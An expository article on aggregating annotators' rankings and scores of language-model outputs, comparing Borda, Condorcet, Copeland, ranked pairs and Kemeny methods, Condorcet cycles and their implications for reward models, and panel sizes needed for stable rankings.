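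Pairwise votes are much less sensitive to the choice of outputs. If A is a Condorcet winner, deleting other outputs can't change that. Deletions can change the rest of the Copeland order, since it depends on how many of the other outputs each one beats, but only if some pairwise votes are tied or the majorities form a cycle.

### What scores add, and what standardizing removes

Scores can distinguish cases that look identical as rankings. Suppose the three annotators who prefer A give it 90 out of 100 and give B 60, while the two dissenters give B 90, A 80 and everything else a score in between. A then averages 86 and B averages 72. If the three instead give A 90 and B 85, and the two give B 90 and A 10, each annotator still ranks A and B in the same order, but A averages 58 and B averages 87.

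Annotators use scales differently. In the table below, annotators 1 and 2 use only the middle of a 1-to-7 scale, while annotator 3 uses nearly all of it.

| | A | B | C | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Annotator 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0.82 |
| Annotator 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 2.16 |
| Average score | 5.00 | 5.67 | 3.33 | | |
| Average standardized score | 0.66 | 0.46 | −1.13 | | |

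B has the highest average score, although two of the three annotators prefer A. The usual correction is to standardize each annotator's scores:

$$z = \frac{\text{score} - \text{annotator's mean}}{\text{annotator's standard deviation}}$$

Here the standard deviation measures how widely an annotator's scores are spread. After standardizing, A wins.

If everyone scores the same outputs, subtracting each annotator's mean can't change the order, because it shifts all of that annotator's scores equally. Only dividing by the spread can change the order. Subtracting the mean helps when annotators score different outputs, since otherwise an output might do well just because a generous annotator scored it.

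Standardizing can also remove real information. Annotator 3 may have used the whole scale because A contains a serious error that the other two missed, and standardizing gives that warning less weight. It can also exaggerate a weak preference. If an annotator sees almost no difference between ten outputs and gives nine of them a 5 and one a 6, the 6 becomes a standardized score of 3.0, the highest possible in a set of ten. That annotator then has as much influence on that output as anyone can. If an annotator gives every output the same score, the formula divides by zero.

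Another drawback of standardizing over all of an annotator's work, instead of prompt by prompt, is that the standardized scores don't directly measure how the annotator ranks the answers to one prompt. Raters for *ELQA* (2022), a collection of questions about English, scored five answers to each question. Its appendix notes that their standardized scores have this problem because they ignore which answers belong to the same question.

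Machine translation researchers have the most experience with standardizing scores, which can change which system wins. In *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), Lan-Bridge came first on raw scores but not on standardized ones. Standardizing can't remove a mistake that annotators share, though. In both of that study's formats, a human translation finished last, although the researchers had expected it to be the best.

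In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested how often a repeated evaluation would produce the same ranking of translation systems. Professional translators marked errors, and a formula turned these into scores. Harsh raters gave larger penalties and so had more influence on the averages. Riley and colleagues recommend standardizing each rater's scores, but only weakly, because it helped most in studies badly designed in other ways. They much more strongly recommend having the same rater judge every system's output for a given input, which already stops one system from getting all the lenient raters. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows their method, averaging the annotators' scores for each passage and standardizing them.

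As Lanctot and colleagues point out, rankings don't need this correction. But they lose whatever the scores showed about strength of preference.

### Ties

When an annotator considers two outputs equal, average rank gives both the mean of the places they occupy, so two outputs that share second and third place each get 2.5. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses this method.

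A pairwise majority rule has to specify how to count ties. Suppose two annotators prefer A, one prefers B and two call them equal. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* compares votes for A with votes for B, so A wins 2 to 1. *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair* (2026), an economics paper, requires more than half of all votes, so neither wins. The two definitions always agree when an odd number of annotators give complete rankings without ties, but many projects allow ties and should report which definition they use.

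Projects also differ in how many Copeland points they give for a tied contest. Dery (2022), in *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment*, describes a family of Copeland rules that give anywhere from 0 to 1 point. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* subtracts losses from wins instead, which produces the same order as giving half a point for each tie.

The median produces the most ties in the combined ranking. Dery had 27 students grade ten class projects on a five-point scale, and every project's median was either "Outstanding" or "Very Good". Yet students could say which of two projects they preferred when asked to compare them. Dery's system therefore prompts students to compare any two projects they gave the same grade, then uses the Borda count or Copeland's rule to order projects with equal medians.

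### Careless and dishonest annotators

Suppose one of the five annotators ranks ten outputs at random. In a pairwise vote, that ranking can change the result only for pairs on which the other four annotators split 2 to 2. With average rank, it affects every pair, typically moving the gap between two outputs' averages by about 0.9 of a place, which is more than the gap between many neighbouring outputs. The median rank usually changes little, because one stray rank can move it at most to the next position in the sorted list of ranks. An average score can change a lot if the random annotator uses the ends of the scale.

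A dishonest annotator can do more damage by aiming for a particular result. Suppose three annotators rank A first and B second, and two rank B first and A second. A wins by pairwise vote, by median rank and by average rank, with an average of 1.4 against 1.6. If one of the two who prefer B falsely ranks A fourth, A's average rises to 1.8 and B wins by averaging. The lie doesn't change A's median or the result of the pairwise vote, because that annotator was already voting for B over A and the other three still prefer A to everything else.

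According to *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), the French Academy of Sciences tried Borda's method and dropped it because a voter could manipulate it. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men".

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (*Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, 2024) measured how easily a single voter can benefit from lying in groups of 5 to 21 voters, about the size of an annotation panel. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks to choose a false ranking using only partial information about the other votes, such as who was winning each pairwise contest. The networks easily learned to manipulate the Borda count. Of the eight methods tested, the most resistant were Minimax and Split Cycle, which always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. Copeland's rule was not tested, so it may not be as resistant. According to *Dominating Manipulations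 in Voting with Partial Information* (2011), both Borda's rule and Copeland's are vulnerable to a voter who knows all the other votes.

Most annotators don't know how the others voted, which gives them less reason to lie about their preferences under any ranking rule. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* proves that a voter with no information has no lie that is sometimes better than the truth and never worse, under the Borda count or any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. In a lab experiment with Borda voting, Kube and Puppe found surprisingly little lying, even among people who knew the others' preferences. Lying became more common when people could also see the others' votes. Manipulation is therefore a weak reason to reject averaging when hired annotators work separately and don't care which output wins. It is a stronger reason when a company's staff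 rank their own model against a competitor's, or when users want to influence how a chatbot answers political questions.

Annotators can manipulate scores more easily than rankings. They can exaggerate a score to sway the result, but when there are only two outputs, they gain nothing by misreporting their ranking. Maskin gives this as one reason for preferring rankings.

### The case for majority vote

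In 1788, Condorcet objected that Borda's rule uses comparisons with Jack to decide between Peter and Paul. In the ten-output example, people's opinions of C to J decide whether A beats B. Someone who wants to know which of the two the panel prefers can reasonably answer A, by 3 to 2, and consider nothing else relevant.

Under this requirement, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, the combined order of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Pairwise majority vote meets it. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule can meet it and also always produce an order, respect unanimous preferences and avoid copying one person's ranking. Majority vote fails to produce an order when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

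Kenneth May showed in a 1952 paper that majority vote is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds when a voter moves an option up. This further supports majority vote, but not over average rank, because the two methods always agree when there are only two options.

The strongest objection to majority vote is that it can't distinguish a narrow preference from strong opposition. Two of the five annotators put A last, but the result would be the same if they had put it second. If the annotators are trying to identify a correct order, ignoring how low those two put A could be a serious mistake. Perhaps A is a well-written explanation of the tides with one false statement that only they noticed. Or they may have misunderstood the instructions, in which case ignoring how low they put A is right. The rankings can't show which happened, so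 somebody should read A and ask the two annotators why they put it last.

### The case for averaging

Borda argued that a ranking contains more information than a set of separate votes, and that a good rule should use it. If an annotator ranks A, B, C, nothing suggests that B is closer to either A or C, so Borda treated the two gaps as equal.

Maskin gives a more careful version. Suppose an annotator privately values three outputs at 9, 6 and 2, and an observer doesn't know which value belongs to which output. If the annotator ranks X first, Z second and Y third, the gap between X and Y is 9 − 2 = 7. If the order is X, Y, Z, the gap is only 9 − 6 = 3, and if it is Z, X, Y, the gap is 6 − 2 = 4. The same reasoning works for any three values, so if every output is equally likely to have each value, two outputs are further apart in quality, on average, when a third ranks between them.

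Maskin therefore replaces Arrow's requirement with a weaker one, under which the combined order of two options may depend only on how each person orders them and how many others each person places between them. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only rule that meets this requirement together with several mild ones, such as treating all voters alike. Another mild requirement is that if separate groups all produce the same order, its top option must also win when the groups combine. The result depends on the full list of requirements, since Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that meet the weaker requirement and many of the others but are far from the Borda count.

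The assumption that any output is equally likely to have any value is reasonable if all ten come from the same model in the same way, but it fails if one comes from one model and the other nine are near-copies from another. The dissenters' rankings then put A and B nine places apart even if they differ little in quality. Maskin's requirement prevents the kind of vote splitting that hurt Kasich, but it doesn't prevent this problem, which can be avoided by removing near-duplicates before annotation.

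Averaging has another advantage when a project repeats its evaluation with a second panel. If both panels pick the same winner, average rank guarantees that it also wins when their votes are combined. Lanctot and colleagues cite a proof that no rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can guarantee this, unless the rule uses chance. Such a rule can fail only when at least one panel has no Condorcet winner, because an output that wins all its pairwise votes in both panels also wins them all in the combined panel.

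### Which rule people favour

In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) tested which rule people use when they choose for others. In their main experiment, 405 students in Zurich chose for groups of five people, knowing only how each person ranked the options. The researchers used 17 sets of rankings on which common rules disagree and matched each student to the rule that best fitted their choices.

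Fewer than 5% of the students followed Condorcet's majority rule. The figure rose to 10.6% when counting every rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Most students gave points for places, as Borda did, but 62.5% put more weight on avoiding last places than the Borda count does. With three options, the Borda count treats moving from third to second as equal to moving from second to first, but these students treated moving from third to second as worth more.

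One set of rankings closely resembles the case of A and B. Three of five people preferred A to B, and A won all its pairwise votes, which made it the Condorcet winner. But B had the better average place, 2.0 against 2.2, because A's places were 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 while B's were 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. Of the students, 21% chose A and 69% chose B. In a similar experiment with 805 people in the United States and 712 in Sweden, 8% of the US participants and 6% of the Swedish participants chose the Condorcet winner in both of two such cases.

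The students also seemed to reason as Maskin does. In another case, three people ranked the options B, A, C, one ranked them A, B, C and one ranked them A, C, B. Almost nobody chose C, and 63% chose A. When students could no longer choose C but still saw it in the rankings, 57% chose A. When the researchers removed C from the rankings too, 99% chose B, the majority's favourite. The students had evidently used C's position to judge how much people liked A and B.

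This is good evidence that majority vote isn't what most people mean by a fair compromise. But the students were assigning work or allocating a donation, so their choices affected other people. They gave less weight to avoiding last places when deciding which political party would receive money. Someone judging which explanation of the tides is more accurate may reason differently. The experiment is most relevant to projects that want to satisfy a population with different tastes, for which it supports averaging, or even a rule that penalizes last places more heavily. Ambuehl and Bernheim note in a later version of the study, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2021, revised 2024), that these preferences are difficult to act on because the principles that make manipulation hard tend to produce outcomes that people dislike.

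### When the rules agree

With two outputs and no ties, majority vote and average rank always choose the same winner. An output's average rank is 1 plus the share of annotators who prefer the other output, so an average of 1.4 for A means that 40% prefer B. The median rank also gives the same winner if the panel has an odd number of members, but average scores may give a different one.

If every annotator submits the same ranking, all the rules return that ranking. They also all place X above Y whenever every annotator does. In that case, X has the better average and the better median. It also has more Copeland points, because it beats Y and does at least as well as Y against every other output.

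The rules can give different orders even for a short list. For one set of rankings of five options in *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, Copeland's rule gives the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and Borda's gives 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that conflicts least with everyone's pairwise preferences, gives 2, 1, 3, 4, 5.

However, the two rules can disagree only to a limited extent. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against every other output, so its Borda score is always above average. With ten outputs, its average rank must be better than 5.5.

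Nanson's method, one of the rules in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, uses this fact. It repeatedly removes every output with below-average Borda points and recalculates the points for those that remain. A Condorcet winner always survives. In the ten-output example, it removes F to J first, then D and E, then C, and finally B, which leaves A, the majority winner.

Real votes may produce fewer conflicts between methods than constructed examples suggest. *The Unexpected Empirical Consensus Among Consensus Methods* (Regenwetter and colleagues, 2007) compared majority vote, the Borda count and plurality in four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates, and found strong statistical support for an unexpected degree of agreement among them. But these elections had many voters. In a panel of five, one person changing their mind can reverse a 3 to 2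 vote, so the methods may disagree more often.

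## When majority preferences go in a circle

Pairwise majority vote doesn't always produce an order. Suppose three annotators rank three explanations of the tides like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | A | B | C |
| Annotator 2 | B | C | A |
| Annotator 3 | C | A | B |

Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison ends 2 to 1, and the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle even though each annotator's own ranking is consistent.

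Each output wins one contest and has an average rank of 2, so Copeland's rule and average rank both give a three-way tie. A knockout format would hide the tie because the output that enters last wins. If a project compares A with B and then the winner with C, C wins. If it starts with B and C, A wins, and if it starts with A and C, B wins. The person who schedules the comparisons therefore picks the winner, probably without realizing it.

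### What a cycle rules out

A reward model cannot match all three majorities, because no three scores can put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They require only that, of any two outputs, the one a majority prefers has the higher score. (The Bradley–Terry formula also requires the gap between the two scores to match the size of the majority.) If no majority vote is tied, such scores exist exactly when there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences rank the outputs, and any scores that decrease down that ranking meet the requirement.

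Checking for cycles only requires looking at groups of three outputs, because any cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this comparison on a longer cycle removes one output at a time until it finds a cycle of three.

With an odd panel and no ties, a project can even count the cyclic triples from the number of contests each output wins. A triple without a cycle has exactly one output that beats the other two, and an output with *w* wins plays that part in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triples. So

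$$\text{cyclic triples} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum \frac{w(w-1)}{2}$$

Ten outputs have no cycle if their wins are 9, 8, 7 and so on down to 0, and at least one cycle if any two of them have the same number of wins.

A cycle doesn't always affect the winner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, relabelled here, the population has these preferences:

| Share who prefer the row to the column | A | B | C | D |
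|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 51% | 46% | 47% |
| B | 49% | | 51% | 48% |
| C | 54% | 49% | | 49% |
| D | 53% | 52% | 51% | |

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but prefer D to all three, D is the Condorcet winner. A team that needs only the best output can choose D. A team that needs a full ranking can't use majority vote to order A, B and C.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, when there are no ties, the outputs divide into a unique sequence of groups. Each group is a single output or a cycle, and every output in an earlier group beats every output in a later one. A cycle among the fifth, sixth and seventh of ten outputs therefore doesn't affect the ranking of the other seven. If there is no Condorcet winner, the first group is a cycle.

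### How often chance alone produces a cycle

The usual baseline assumes that every annotator ranks at random, with all orders equally likely. Real annotators agree more than that, so the figures below describe cases where annotators can't tell the outputs apart or have unrelated preferences.

Three outputs can be ranked in six orders, so three annotators can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. In a cycle, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Each of these preferences needs at least two votes, or six in all. One annotator's ranking can contain at most two of them, so each annotator must supply exactly two and leave out a different one. The only rankings that meet this condition are ABC, BCA and CAB, which can be assigned to three annotators in six ways. The reverse cycle adds another six, so the probability of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

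Ten outputs form 120 triples, so a panel of three annotators would average 6.7 cyclic triples. The number varies widely between panels because triples share outputs, and one output in an odd position can create several cycles at once.

If people rank at random, larger panels make cycles more likely. The probability that a triple cycles rises to 6.9% with five annotators and approaches 8.8% as the panel grows. It stays well below the 25% that would result from deciding each of the three pairs by coin toss, where two of the eight possible results are circular. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, explains that each person's ranking is itself an order, which makes the majority preferences more likely to form an order too. Someone who ranks A above B is more likely than not to rank A above C as well.

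The next table gives the probability that a Condorcet winner exists. Maassen and Bezembinder calculated the figures for small panels in *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner*, and the last row comes from the values that Harrison-Trainor lists.

| Annotators | 3 outputs | 5 outputs | 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 84% | 68% |
| 4 | 44% | 28% | 14% |
| 5 | 93% | 80% | 60% |
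| 6 | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| Very many | 91% | 75% | 51% |

When annotators rank ten outputs at random, there is no Condorcet winner 32% of the time with three annotators, 40% with five, and 49% with a very large panel.

Panels of four and six do much worse, but mostly because of ties. Four people who rank at random split 2 to 2 on any given pair 37.5% of the time, and a single tie stops an output from being a Condorcet winner. This is a good reason to use an odd number of annotators. Letting annotators mark outputs as equal has a similar effect. Maassen and Bezembinder found that with three annotators and three outputs, the probability of a winner falls from 94% to 66% if rankings with ties are as likely as rankings without them.

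A complete order is harder to get than a winner. For a very large panel that ranks five outputs at random, Harrison-Trainor gives a 75% chance of a winner but only a 53% chance of no cycle. Ten outputs can be split into two sets of five. Random rankings of the two sets are independent, so the chance that neither contains a cycle is 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%. The chance of no cycle among all ten is lower still, because a cycle can also include outputs from both sets.

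### What happens as the number of outputs grows

Liu and colleagues, in a paper accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, extend these calculations to outputs that differ in quality, using what they call the Luce model. Each output has a positive weight. An annotator fills first place by drawing an output with probability proportional to its weight, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining outputs. If A, B and C have weights of 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7. When an annotator compares only A and B, A wins with probability 4/6. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with each output's score equal to the logarithm of its weight.

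The proofs assume that all annotators share the same weights, that they rank independently, and that the weights stay between two fixed limits however many outputs there are. For three or more annotators, Liu and colleagues then show that

$$P(\text{at least one cycle}) \geq 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are positive constants that don't depend on *n*. They may depend on the number of annotators and on the limits. As the number of outputs grows, the probability of avoiding every cycle shrinks exponentially.

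A cruder argument for three annotators who rank at random gives the same kind of bound. If the outputs are divided into separate triples, each triple avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, independently of the others. With 30 outputs there are ten triples, which all avoid a cycle with probability (17/18)^10, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 outputs it is over 99%. The true figures are higher because triples that mix outputs from different groups can also form cycles.

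The probability of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero, though more slowly. Apart from logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

where the brackets mean that *m*/2 is rounded up. With three annotators the exponent is −1/2, so once there are many outputs, having four times as many roughly halves the chance of a winner. The exponent is −2/3 for five annotators and −1 for any even number. In their simulations, which used between 100 and 400 outputs, the probabilities fell at the predicted rate. The result holds even if one output has a much larger weight than the rest, provided the ratio between them stays fixed.

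Liu and colleagues conclude from this that RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively, and they recommend training methods that use pairwise preferences directly and so can accept a cycle. Their proof that no scores fit a cycle is sound, but the probabilities don't show that human preferences are usually cyclic. In the Luce model, the preferences of the whole population never form a cycle unless some weights are exactly equal. More than half the population always prefers the output with the larger weight, so majority vote ranks the outputs by weight. Liu and colleagues prove part of this themselves, in a theorem that a Condorcet winner exists whenever preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula and there are no ties. A reward model that used the logarithms of the weights as scores would describe this population perfectly.

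The cycles in their result are sampling error from a small panel. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the population prefers A to B by 67% to 33%, B to C by the same margin, and A to C by 80% to 20%. Three annotators drawn from this population produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, less than half the rate for random rankings. For a panel of 101, the probability is below one in 1,000.

Cycles return if the panel stays at 101 annotators while the list gets longer, because more and more outputs have nearly equal weights. A project with ten outputs per prompt has a fixed list, so as its panel grows, majority preferences come to match the order of the weights. Liu and colleagues say that people usually rank only a few outputs, and they leave open what happens when the panel and the list grow together.

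Cycles still aren't rare in the panels that projects use. In the earlier example, the quality of ten outputs varies like draws from a bell curve, and annotators agree on 73% of pairs. About 60% of people prefer the fifth output to the sixth, so the majority of a five-person panel will prefer the sixth 32% of the time. Several neighbouring pairs in the middle of the list are just as close, and a few reversals there can easily form a cycle.

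Adding annotators won't remove a cycle that exists in the population. If a third of all people held each of the three rankings at the start of this section, a panel of 10,000 would almost certainly show the cycle, while a panel of three might miss it. The Luce model excludes such populations because everyone in it shares the same weights. Liu and colleagues did one calculation that allows them. They divided a population at random among the six possible orders of three outputs, and about 6% of the divisions were cyclic. But real opinions don't divide at random, so only data can show how often real preferences are cyclic.

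### How often cycles occur in real data

The best data come from elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, turned survey ratings from 253 national elections in 59 countries into individual rankings. On average, about 1,700 people per survey rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. A cycle left no Condorcet winner in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011.

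Barbaro and Kurella tested whether the Peruvian cycle was sampling error. They drew 10,000 new samples from the original respondents, with repeats allowed, and about 74% of the samples had no cycle. When they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared from every sample, and one candidate was the Condorcet winner in 97% of them. Annotation projects can resample their panels in the same way, although the test isn't very informative with only three or five annotators. Four other elections had a cycle among the candidates below the winner.

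Other kinds of ranking vary more than national elections do. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers many sets of rankings, including results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France, so the "voters" aren't always people. One option beat every other in 86% of cases, and in another 8% the best option tied at least one contest but lost none. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option. For rankings of cities, the corresponding figures were 37%, 28% and 35%.

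Cycles may be rare in elections because voters judge parties on only a few issues. If everyone places the options along one line, such as left to right, and prefers options closer to their own position, an odd number of voters can't produce a cycle. The same would be true of ten explanations of the tides that differed only in length, if each annotator preferred explanations closer to their own ideal length. If the explanations also differed in accuracy and tone, a cycle could occur. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators often disagreed about a pair because of more than one such quality.

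*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for cycles among four language models and found none. The models judged how firmly each of 253 answers that Japanese companies gave to investors committed the company to something. Each combination of five sets of instructions, three temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is) and three accuracy measures counted as one voter, for a total of 45. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat each of the other three models in a majority of the 45 combinations.

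This is weak evidence that cycles are rare. Four models form only four triples, and even a very large panel of voters who ranked four options at random would avoid a cycle 74% of the time. The 45 voters also weren't people ranking outputs, and they weren't independent, since all of them scored the same models on the same 253 answers.

The elections suggest that large groups with real and stable preferences seldom have cyclic majorities, so a cycle in a panel of three or five annotators is more likely to come from sampling error than from a cycle in the population's preferences. But parties differ from one another far more than ten samples from the same language model do, and voters have usually had years to form a view of them. So the election figures are little help in estimating how often a small panel will produce a cycle when it ranks similar outputs.

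### Breaking a cycle with ranked pairs

When majorities form a cycle, any combined order has to overrule at least one of them. An obvious choice is to overrule the weakest, which requires majorities of different sizes. Suppose nine annotators rank three outputs:

| Number of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Each output has one win, so Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. The average rank is 17/9 (about 1.9) for both A and B and 20/9 (about 2.2) for C, so averaging puts C last but can't separate A and B.

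Ranked pairs, a method devised by Nicolaus Tideman, works as follows.

1. List the pairwise majorities from strongest to weakest.
2. Accept each one in turn, unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In that case, skip it.
3. Read the order from the majorities that remain.

Here the method accepts B over C, then A over B. It skips C over A, which would complete the cycle, so the order is A, B, C. If there is no cycle, the method gives the ordinary majority order. It always puts a Condorcet winner first.

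The result overrules the five of nine annotators who preferred C to A. That is less troubling than overruling the seven who preferred B to C, but the evidence for putting A first is thin, because one annotator ranking the answers differently would have been enough to change the winner. If one of the four who ranked A, B, C had ranked B, C, A instead, A would still have beaten B, by 5 to 4, but C would have beaten A by 6 to 3. Ranked pairs would then have overruled the preference for A over B and put B first. If instead one of the three who ranked B, C, A had ranked B, A, C, there would have been no cycle, because A would have beaten C by 5 to 4.

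OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, used ranked pairs to combine the rankings in its training data. Volunteers dragged the replies to a message into order and were told to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first. The project collected three rankings of each set of replies. The developers combined several people's rankings because preferences vary too much for one person's ranking to be reliable. In their example, two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C. The method first accepts A over C, which all three volunteers support, and later A over B, which two support.

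With only three rankings, though, ranked pairs has no basis for breaking a cycle. As the count of 216 combinations showed, three annotators can produce a cycle of three outputs only if every contest ends 2 to 1. The majorities are then equally strong, so which one the method skips depends on the order in which the software processes ties. OpenAssistant's published settings also allow at most two replies per message. Two replies can't form a cycle, and ranked pairs gives the same result as majority vote for them, so the method can only have mattered for messages with more than two replies.

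The three rankings at the start of this section are symmetric in A, B and C, so any rule that treats all annotators alike and all outputs alike must return a tie. A project can record the tie or ask more people. If it adds two annotators, they will break the cycle two times out of three even if both rank at random. The new winner is therefore weak evidence of a real preference, especially if it wins by only one vote.

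*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) proposes a method that uses all the margins together, based on PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. The method models a person who moves from output to output, always towards one that beat the current output and more often towards one that beat it by a large margin. The person may also stay put, and is more likely to do so at outputs with large victories and small defeats. An output's score is the share of time the person spends there in the long run. For the nine annotators, the scores are 0.38 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.29 for C, so this method also gives the ranking A, B, C. The scores are close because each output wins one contest and loses one.

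### The Kemeny rule and its cost

The Kemeny rule considers every possible order and counts its conflicts with the annotators. There is one conflict each time an annotator prefers the lower of two outputs to the higher. The order with the fewest conflicts wins. For the nine annotators, the counts are:

| Order | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 |
| B, C, A | 12 |
| B, A, C | 13 |
| C, A, B | 14 |
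| A, C, B | 15 |
| C, B, A | 17 |

The order A, B, C conflicts with the three annotators who prefer B to A, the two who prefer C to B, and the five who prefer C to A. With three outputs, the Kemeny rule and ranked pairs both break a cycle by overruling its weakest majority, so they produce the same ranking. With four or more outputs, their rankings can differ, because the Kemeny rule may overrule one fairly strong majority instead of several weaker ones.

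The Kemeny rule has a statistical justification if the aim is to recover a true order from annotators who make mistakes. If every annotator has the same probability, above one half, of ordering each pair correctly, and the mistakes are independent, then the order with the fewest conflicts is the most likely to be the true one, since it requires the fewest mistakes. The assumption of equal probability is unrealistic, because people make fewer mistakes on pairs that are far apart in quality. If annotators disagree because they want different things, there may be no true order. The Kemeny order is then a compromise, and the percentages for each pair describe the panel better than any single order.

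An ordinary computer can apply the Kemeny rule to ten outputs in seconds, although people often avoid the rule because the number of possible orders grows so quickly. Three outputs have six possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. Checking the 45 pairs in every order of ten outputs takes about 163 million steps.

A faster method first finds the best order for every set of two outputs, then for every set of three, and so on. To order a set of five, it tries each of the five outputs in last place and looks up the best order for the other four, which it has already found. For ten outputs this takes 5,120 trials, so computing time is no reason to avoid the Kemeny rule, even across many thousands of prompts. For 20 outputs it takes about 10 million trials, compared with more than two billion billion possible orders. The work still roughly doubles with each additional output, so lists of 50 or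 100 usually need approximate methods.

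## How many annotators make a combined ranking stable

For ten outputs and typical levels of agreement, a stable combined ranking needs from about five annotators to several hundred, depending on which result a second panel has to reproduce. Five annotators produce average ranks that correlate at about 0.9 with another panel's. It takes about 15 to identify the winner reliably and more than 100 to do the same for the full order. Measuring the share of people who prefer one output to another, to within five percentage points, takes nearly 400. All these figures rest on simple models of disagreement, so they are starting points to check against a project's own data.

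### One pair of outputs

Suppose that careful people would agree on which of two outputs is better, and that each annotator independently reports this shared view with probability *q*. Two annotators give the same answer if both are right or both are wrong, so 73% agreement means

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives *q* = 0.84. Each annotator is right more often than two annotators agree, because it takes only one mistake to make them disagree.

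A majority of three is right if all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.93$$

The same calculation for five annotators gives 97%. Two separate panels of five then choose the same output 94% of the time.

Data from OpenAI's summarization project allow a rough check of the model. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single annotator's label agreed with a researcher's choice 72% of the time, and the most common label from three annotators agreed 77% of the time. If researchers and annotators are equally accurate, the model predicts 78% for three annotators. It also predicts that agreement can't exceed 83% however many annotators vote, because the researcher makes mistakes too.

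If everyone had instead agreed on 44% of the comparisons and chosen at random on the rest, two people would still agree 72% of the time, but the majority of three labels would match a researcher no more often than a single label would. The rise to 77% therefore suggests that much of the disagreement was error that a vote can remove. It can't show that every comparison was equally hard, because it comes from a subset of the data and similar agreement rates in the project have standard errors of two to four points.

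### A full order of ten outputs

A full ranking is correct only if all 45 pairs are in the right order. If every pair is equally hard and mistakes on different pairs are independent, the probability of this is the probability of getting one pair right, raised to the 45th power.

| Annotators | Majority right on one pair | All 45 pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% |
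| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 7 | 98% | 49% |
| 11 | 99.6% | 84% |
| 15 | 99.9% | 96% |

By this calculation, 15 annotators are enough for a 95% chance of the right order. But neither assumption is true of real rankings.

The comparisons in a ranking aren't independent, because they must all fit a single order. Someone who judged three pairs independently, with an 84% chance of being right on each, would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse, 13.5% of the time. A ranking can't contain such a cycle, but independent judgments of every pair among ten outputs would contain about 16.

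The assumption of equal difficulty is a bigger problem, because annotators disagree most about the middle of a list. They may also compare some pairs less carefully than others, since Dery notes that people often find it hard to rank more than seven items.

The earlier example of ten outputs whose quality varies like draws from a bell curve is more realistic. Annotators still agree on 73% of pairs overall, but only 60% of people prefer the fifth output to the sixth. A majority vote of 15 annotators gets that pair right 79% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 annotators. Several other neighbouring pairs are nearly as close, so about 120 annotators are needed for a 95% chance of getting the entire order right.

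Identifying the best output takes far fewer annotators. About 70% of people prefer the first output to the second, and a majority of 15 ranks them correctly 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a majority of five. For two separate panels to agree on this pair 95% of the time, each needs slightly more than 20 members, because either panel can be wrong. If the top two outputs were as close as the fifth and sixth, identifying the best would also take 65 annotators.

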